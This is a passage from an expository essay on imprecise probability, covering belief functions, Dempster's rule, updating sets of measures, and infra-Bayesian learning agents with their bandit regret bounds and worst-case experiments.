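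White objects that this violates the reflection principle, which requires your present probability to match what you expect it to be later. By that principle, if you know that you will end up with the interval from 0 to 1, you should adopt it now.

The usual reply is that each measure in the set does satisfy the principle. If the jailer says "b" whenever he can, prisoner a has a 2/3 chance of hearing "b", after which his chance of living is 1/2, and a 1/3 chance of hearing "c", after which it is 0. The average is 1/3, as the principle requires. If the jailer instead says "c" whenever he can, the two results swap. The interval is 0 to 1/2 after either answer, but a measure that gives 1/2 after one answer gives 0 after the other.

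Halpern calls dilation in this case "arguably acceptable", and I agree. The prisoner never knew how the jailer chooses between names, but this matters only once the jailer has spoken. Halpern also mentions work with Peter Grünwald on when it may be best to ignore the new information and keep the old probability. Dilation causes more trouble when an agent has to make a plan and stick to it.

### Learning from coin tosses

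Halpern thinks a different failure is perhaps more serious. Suppose you know that a coin's chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and that the tosses are independent. You toss it 99 times, get 66 heads, and want to know the chance of heads on the next toss.

The set contains two measures, one for each bias. Since the tosses are independent under each measure, conditioning on the first 99 leaves the probability of heads on the next toss at "1/3 or 2/3". Yet a sequence with 66 heads and 33 tails is 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) times as likely with the 2/3 coin as with the 1/3 coin. A Bayesian who initially considered the two biases equally likely would now be almost certain that the coin favours heads.

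Oddly, the method does identify the coin in the most extreme case. If the coin has either two heads or two tails, a single toss shows which, because one measure assigned the result probability zero and is discarded. But if the possible biases are 0.005 and 0.995, both measures remain.

This suggested to Halpern the remedy of dropping the measures that made the evidence too unlikely. He found it in print only in a 2005 paper by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. You choose a number q between 0 and 1, find the highest probability that any measure in the set assigned to the evidence, and keep only the measures that assigned it at least q times that probability. For the coin, any q above about one in 8.6 billion eliminates the 1/3 bias. If the set contains every bias from 1/3 to 2/3, the remaining measures will almost certainly converge to the true one as you keep tossing. A larger q makes you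 learn faster but more likely to throw out the right measure.

At q = 1, you keep only the measures that made the evidence as likely as possible. For a belief function, these are the measures that place inside B all the mass that can go there, so the result is Dempster's conditioning. The prisoner's problem returns if q is too large. On hearing "b", prisoner a would drop the jailers who were unlikely to say it, and for any q above 3/4 his lower bound would rise above 1/3. The same would happen if he heard "c". With q = 0.01, he keeps every possible jailer, and the coin tosses still determine the coin's bias.

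You could instead treat the coin's bias as one of the uncertain events and give it a range of prior probabilities. This doesn't help if the range is the whole interval from 0 to 1. Measures that give the 2/3 bias probability 0 or 1 never change it, so the updated probabilities still range from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. It quotes Walley's response that total ignorance is a trivial state, and that priors close to it can still lead to reasonable conclusions. For example, if the prior probability of the 2/3 bias is anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99, then after 66 heads its lower bound is above 0.9999999.

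### Updating beliefs or combining evidence

In *Two Views of Belief* (1990), Halpern and Fagin argued that many of the known problems with belief functions come from confusing two ways of understanding them, as generalised probabilities (such as inner measures) and as representations of evidence. It makes sense to update a generalised probability when you learn something, but to combine belief functions only if they represent evidence.

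Dempster's rule of combination combines two belief functions. For each pair of sets, one from each mass function, you multiply the two masses and put the product on the sets' intersection. You then discard any mass on the empty set and scale up the rest to sum to 1. Dempster's conditioning is the special case in which the second mass function assigns all its mass to B.

For example, Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, considers a witness you think is 70% reliable, who testifies that a killer is male. The testimony puts mass 0.7 on "man" and leaves 0.3 on {man, woman}. Suppose a second, independent witness, whom you consider 60% reliable, agrees. The uncommitted mass falls to 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the belief in "man" rises to 0.88. If the second witness says "woman" instead, the conflict between the two testimonies has mass 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Discarding this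 mass and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives about 0.48 on "man", 0.31 on "woman" and 0.21 uncommitted.

Halpern and Fagin understand evidence as a mapping from probability functions to probability functions. For example, the first witness's testimony raises a prior probability of 0.5 that the killer is a man to about 0.77, and a prior of 0.2 to about 0.45.

Dempster's rule can give wrong answers if you apply it to generalised probabilities. Suppose two people each tell you that thirty of the hundred marbles are red and the rest are blue or yellow. You have learned the same thing twice, so the probability of red should stay at 0.3. But combining the two identical mass functions gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 0.16. As *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) explains, when two sources each place an unknown probability measure in some set, you should intersect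 the sets. Dempster's rule requires distinct pieces of evidence, and the two sources' evidence is linked because it concerns the same measure.

*Evidential Reasoning in a Categorial Perspective* (2013) expresses the distinction in category theory, which studies objects and the arrows between them. Here the objects are belief states, the arrows are updates from one state to another, and combining evidence means following one arrow with the next.

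Shafer and Smets accept that belief functions can represent evidence, but they deny that an unknown probability must lie behind them. In Smets's model, degrees of belief don't come from any probability, and the set of compatible measures is a by-product. He justifies Dempster's rules partly on the grounds that the order of the evidence makes no difference.

His murder case shows the appeal of this position. Suppose the only male suspects are Phil and Tom, and you learn that Phil is innocent. Under Dempster's conditioning, the 0.7 on {Phil, Tom} moves to Tom. If you instead condition every compatible measure that allows Phil to be innocent, the bounds for Tom are 0 and 1. The lower bound is 0 because one of the measures gave Phil 0.7 and a woman 0.3, so clearing Phil leaves only the woman. The witness's testimony then has no effect on the bounds for Tom, which is hard to accept.

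Another of his examples is less convincing. A circuit in a machine has failed. The first of two factories makes green circuits, and the second makes white or pink ones. A sensor shows that the broken circuit isn't pink. Smets holds that this shouldn't change your belief that it came from the first factory, because colour has nothing to do with failure. But if your initial beliefs in the two factories are 0.3 and 0.7, the masses match those of the bag of marbles after you learn that the marble isn't blue. If half of the second factory's circuits are pink, the sensor has ruled out half the ways the circuit could have come from there, and the probability that it came from the first factory rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46. Smets accepts the Bayesian answer if a random process selected the circuit, but says there was no such process here. It's not clear why that should matter, since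 you know just as little about the circuit's colour either way.

Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, calls the approach based on sets of measures "a different theory", with different standard examples. His own standard example is a message in a random code. Someone picks a code at random, with known probabilities, and sends you a message. You can decode it with each code, getting a different meaning each time, but you don't know which code the sender used. Your belief in A is the total probability of the codes under which the message implies A.

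Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, questions the usefulness of this number, the probability that the evidence proves A. Someone diagnosing a faulty circuit normally wants the probability that a component is faulty, not the probability that it must be faulty. Pearl also argues that beliefs updated in this way can't be a basis for rational decisions.

Shafer requires anyone using Dempster's rule to judge that the bodies of evidence involve independent uncertainties, and he adds that Bayesian conditioning requires the same kind of judgement. Prisoner a cannot reasonably judge the uncertainties independent, because the name that the jailer gives depends on who will live. And a belief function that comes from an inner measure is already derived from a probability measure. So for nonmeasurable events, it is better to condition every compatible measure, and to keep the whole set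 of measures if more evidence may follow.

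## Choosing actions with these bounds, and infra-Bayesian agents

To choose between actions, you need to know what each one is worth as well as how likely the events are. The lower expectation of an action is the least expected payoff that any compatible measure gives it. If the compatible measures are all the extensions of μ, you can calculate it from the blocks X₁, …, Xₖ and their probabilities a₁, …, aₖ:

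lower expectation = a₁ × (worst payoff in X₁) + … + aₖ × (worst payoff in Xₖ)

As with the inner measure, the extension that puts each block's whole weight on its worst possibility gives the lowest expected value. For a belief function, the sets with positive mass replace the blocks. If an action has value 1 when A happens and 0 otherwise, only the blocks wholly inside A contribute, so the lower expectation is the inner measure of A.

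### Betting on the marbles

For a draw from the bag with thirty red marbles and seventy that are blue or yellow, a ticket that pays 2 for red, 5 for blue and 1 for yellow has a lower expectation of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. Halpern looks at simpler bets that pay $1 if you win and nothing if you lose. Their lower expectations are the inner measures, which are 0.3 for red, 0 for blue, 0.3 for "red or yellow" and 0.7 for "blue or yellow".

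An agent that picks the highest lower expectation therefore prefers red to blue, and "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". Most people in experiments have the same two preferences. No single probability measure can explain both, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue, while the second, where yellow wins either bet, requires the opposite. Daniel Ellsberg published essentially this paradox in 1961. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for preferences that lead to this worst-case rule.

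One rival rule ranks an action above another only if its expected payoff is at least as high under every measure in the set. This rule can't rank the bets on red and blue, because the probability of blue could be 0 or 0.7. The worst-case rule always gives a ranking, but its choice can depend on which actions are available. Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that a randomised choice can have a better worst case than any fixed one. If you toss a fair coin to decide between betting on blue and betting on yellow, you win with probability 0.35 whatever is in the bag. That beats the bet on red, even though blue and yellow each have a worst case of 0 on their own.

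Lower expectations also preserve information that bounds on events lose, such as the fact that a bag has equal numbers of blue and yellow marbles. A bet that pays 1 on blue and loses 1 on yellow has a lower expectation of 0 for that bag, but −1/2 for the bag with at most 50 of each. (Halpern prints −1, but yellow can't have a probability above 1/2.) In general, two closed convex sets of measures with the same lower expectations are identical.

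### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning agents that choose by lower expectation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, began publishing it in 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They were responding to a weakness in the guarantees for Bayesian learners, which usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. An agent in the real world has no such hypothesis, because the world contains the agent itself and may contain more complex agents.

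An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe just part of the environment, such as that every other bit in a stream is 0. The hypothesis is then the set of all probability distributions over streams with that property, and it can be true however complicated the remaining bits are. The agent looks for the policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) with the best worst case over the set.

A closed convex set of distributions like this is a credal set. An infradistribution is more general: it is a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a measure whose total weight need not be 1, and b is a constant. Each pair gives a payoff function f, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the value

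m(f) + b

where m(f) is the total of the payoffs weighted by m. The infradistribution gives f the lowest value that any of its pairs gives. The set must be closed and convex, and a payoff of 0 everywhere must have value 0, and a payoff of 1 everywhere value 1. The full definition adds some technical conditions. It also puts in every pair that would never change the lowest value, including some with negative weights, so that two different sets always disagree about some payoff.

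A credal set is the special case in which every pair that matters has a probability measure for m and 0 for b. Inner measures are a narrower case, in which the weight of each block is fixed and m can divide that weight within the block in any way.

The link between inner measures and infra-Bayesianism is mathematical rather than historical. Kosoy and Appel came up with the idea of using sets of distributions on their own, before they found the literature on imprecise probability. The two 2026 papers discussed below trace the idea to Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, and neither cites Fagin and Halpern's work on inner measures. The infra-Bayesian posts also use "belief function" in a different sense, unrelated to masses. There it is a function that takes a policy and returns the set of distributions over histories that could result from it (or, more generally, a set of pairs).

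### A bet that the prisoner should accept

The constant b addresses a problem with updating. Suppose prisoner a can buy a ticket after he hears the jailer's answer. The ticket costs 0.30 and pays 1 if he lives. Before he hears the answer, his chance of living is exactly 1/3, so a plan to buy the ticket whatever the jailer says has an expected value of 1/3 − 0.30 = 1/30.

Now the jailer says "b". If the prisoner conditions every measure, his chance of living ranges from 0 to 1/2 and the ticket's lower expectation is −0.30, so he refuses it. He would also refuse if the jailer said "c", so he is certain to abandon a plan he thought was worth having. An agent is dynamically consistent if it never does this, meaning that its choices after seeing the evidence are those of the best plan it could have made beforehand.

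The table shows each plan's net payoff in the four outcomes, again written with the survivor first and the jailer's answer second. The first two outcomes form one block.

| Plan | (a, b) | (a, c) | (b, c) | (c, b) | Lower expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| accept after either answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1/30 |
| accept only after "b" | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| accept only after "c" | 0 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |
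| refuse after either answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the prisoner has heard "b" and had planned to accept after "c", he should compare the first and third rows. Accepting is worth 1/30 and refusing is worth −0.1, so he accepts.

Let α again be the chance that the jailer says "b" when a lives. Accepting after "b" adds 0.7α/3 − 0.1 to the plan's expected value, and accepting after "c" adds 0.7(1 − α)/3 − 0.1. Each amount depends on α, but their sum is always 1/30. Conditioning on "b" causes a problem because the prisoner then ignores the second amount, and the value of the remaining bet depends on α.

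### The infra-Bayesian update

The infra-Bayesian update keeps the second amount. It needs a function g, the payoff the agent expected wherever the evidence turned out to be false. When the agent learns B, the update removes the part of m outside B from each pair (m, b) and adds the expected value of g over that part to b. The constant differs between measures, so each measure needs its own. Diffractor and Vanessa argue for this update with a similar case, where an agent sees a coin land and must then say "heads" or "tails".

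The agent then shifts and rescales the values so that 0 is again worth 0 and 1 is worth 1. Write V(f, g) for the value, before the update, of getting f if B is true and g if it is false. The new value of f is

(V(f, g) − V(0, g)) / (V(1, g) − V(0, g))

With a single probability measure, g has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every V in the formula and the subtractions cancel it. The result is ordinary conditional expectation. With a set of measures, g affects which measure is the worst.

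To apply the formula to the ticket, we add 0.30 to every payoff so that they run from 0 to 1. If g comes from the plan to accept after "c", V(0, g) is 0 and V(1, g) is 2/3. The new value of accepting is (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2, and the new value of refusing is 0.2 / (2/3) = 0.3. The two actions rank in the same order as in the table. This always holds because the update only subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number.

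The rule is equivalent to one that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1993. Pires (2002) explains in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* that, under their rule, an agent that has learned B compares two actions by going back to its earlier preferences and supposing that both actions would have led to the same outcome if B had been false. That common outcome plays the role of g.

If g is 1 everywhere, the best possible payoff, the update turns into Dempster's conditioning. Start from a belief function and let f be 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. Then V(f, 1) is the belief in "A or not B", V(0, 1) is the belief in "not B", and V(1, 1) is 1, so the new value is

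(Bel(A or not B) − Bel(not B)) / (1 − Bel(not B)) = 1 − Pl(not A ∩ B) / Pl(B)

The right-hand side is the belief in A under Dempster's rule. For the prisoner it is (2/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1/2. Gilboa and Schmeidler considered this choice of g suitable for a pessimist, who is disappointed to learn B because something better would have happened otherwise.

If g is 0 everywhere, V(f, 0) is Bel(A ∩ B), V(0, 0) is 0 and V(1, 0) is Bel(B). The new value is

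Bel(A ∩ B) / Bel(B)

For the prisoner, this is 0 / (1/3) = 0. The value for "a dies" is (1/3) / (1/3) = 1, so he is now sure that he will die.

These two answers differ because the worst case depends on the payoff outside B. When g is 1, the payoff outside B is the maximum, so the worst measures are those that make B as likely as possible, which are also the ones Dempster's rule uses. When g is 0, the worst measures make B as unlikely as possible, and the jailer avoids saying "b" whenever he can. Neither constant describes what the prisoner would get after hearing "c", so neither is a good choice for deciding about the ticket.

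### Does the other branch matter?

A drawback of the update is that two agents with the same information and options can choose differently because they had different plans for something that didn't happen. The update also doesn't correct a bad plan. If the prisoner had intended to refuse after "c", then accepting after "b" is worth −0.1 and refusing is worth 0, so he refuses under the update. He has to find the best plan before the jailer speaks.

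Pires prefers to condition every measure, and makes it an axiom that preferences after learning B depend only on what happens in B. She links earlier and later preferences by a condition weaker than dynamic consistency. If you would be indifferent, after learning B, between an action and a fixed prize, then beforehand you must be indifferent between getting that prize for certain and a deal that gives you the action if B is true and the prize if it isn't. Together with Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, this condition forces you to condition every measure, provided they all give B a positive probability. She keeps unlikely measures because a cautious agent wouldn't reject a measure unless it was sure the measure was wrong.

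The prisoner satisfies her axiom and still abandons his plan. For him to keep to it, the update also has to depend on something about the plan.

Hanany and Klibanoff's *Updating preferences with multiple priors* gets dynamic consistency without using b, by applying Bayes' rule to only some of the measures. Which measures are used depends on the event, the available actions and the chosen plan. For the ticket, it would be enough for the prisoner to keep the measures with α of at least 3/7 after "b" and those with α of at most 4/7 after "c", since the chance of living is then at least 0.3.

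### Learning with a guarantee

Much of the recent work on infra-Bayesian learning concerns bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. In Kosoy's 2024 version, each arm has an unknown credal set, and an adversary picks a distribution from it in every round. The agent's regret over N rounds is N times the highest worst-case expected reward of any arm, minus the agent's expected total reward. Regret therefore compares the agent with one that knows the credal sets but not the adversary's choices.

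One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. The expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema is an unknown constant, but the split between the two changes unpredictably with the weather, the films and the lights themselves. Over N days, Kosoy's algorithm has regret of about √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per day shrinks towards zero. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended the regret bounds to a wider class of problems, including reinforcement learning with a finite set of states.

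Neither result showed that a computer could run the learner in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case where it can. The arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the expected outcome. (A further condition keeps the solutions from only just touching the edge of the ball of outcomes.)

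Their simpler learner keeps an ellipsoid of average outcomes it treats as possible. For a block of rounds, it plays the arm with the best worst case within the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid if the observed average falls outside it. The ellipsoid can be enlarged only a logarithmic number of times, and regret grows like T^(2/3) over T rounds. A refined version ends a block early when the outcomes look wrong, reducing regret to about √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from the researchers' notes.

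Small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions on a finite list), make the problem NP-hard. This is discouraging for applying these methods to examples like the bag of marbles with a long list of colours. With a simplex, the planning problem of finding the arm with the best worst case is hard even if you know the true hypothesis.

### Experiments and the cost of caution

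In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent of this kind, for small problems whose state does not change. When its infradistribution contained a single measure, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

The next test had two arms. The first gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4. It misses out on at most 0.3 per round, while a Bayesian agent that is sure the first arm is better can miss out on 0.5. But this is a weak comparison, since a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed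 probabilities would also choose the second arm, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge.

They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second, smaller prize. The agent took only that box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is optimal for the payoffs used. The agent was given the payoffs and the accuracy, so this tested its ability to evaluate whole policies, not its handling of ignorance.

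In the most informative experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm was also a trap, with a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better, but none for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm that looked best to them.

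| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 0.65 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 0.015 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with the right prior and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its regret was about a hundred times that of a Bayesian with the right prior. A regret of 39.6 corresponds to pulling the worse arm 99 times.

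This supports the common objection that worst-case choice is too cautious. Diffractor and Vanessa reply that the worst case is only a guarantee, and that you will do better if no adversary is working against you. That is true, but it doesn't help much when the guarantee is low. In the safe worlds, the agent collected about 0.3 per pull and never faced the trap, while an arm that yielded 0.7 was available.

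A better reply is that the agent was cautious because the set it was given allowed any probability of a risky world from 0 to 1. Judging by the regrets, pulling the trapped arm loses about 9.6 on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. So once you know which arm is which, a single pull of the better arm is worth it if the chance of a risky world is below 4%. If you have grounds for capping that chance at 3%, you can restrict the set accordingly, and the worst-case rule will then choose the better arm.
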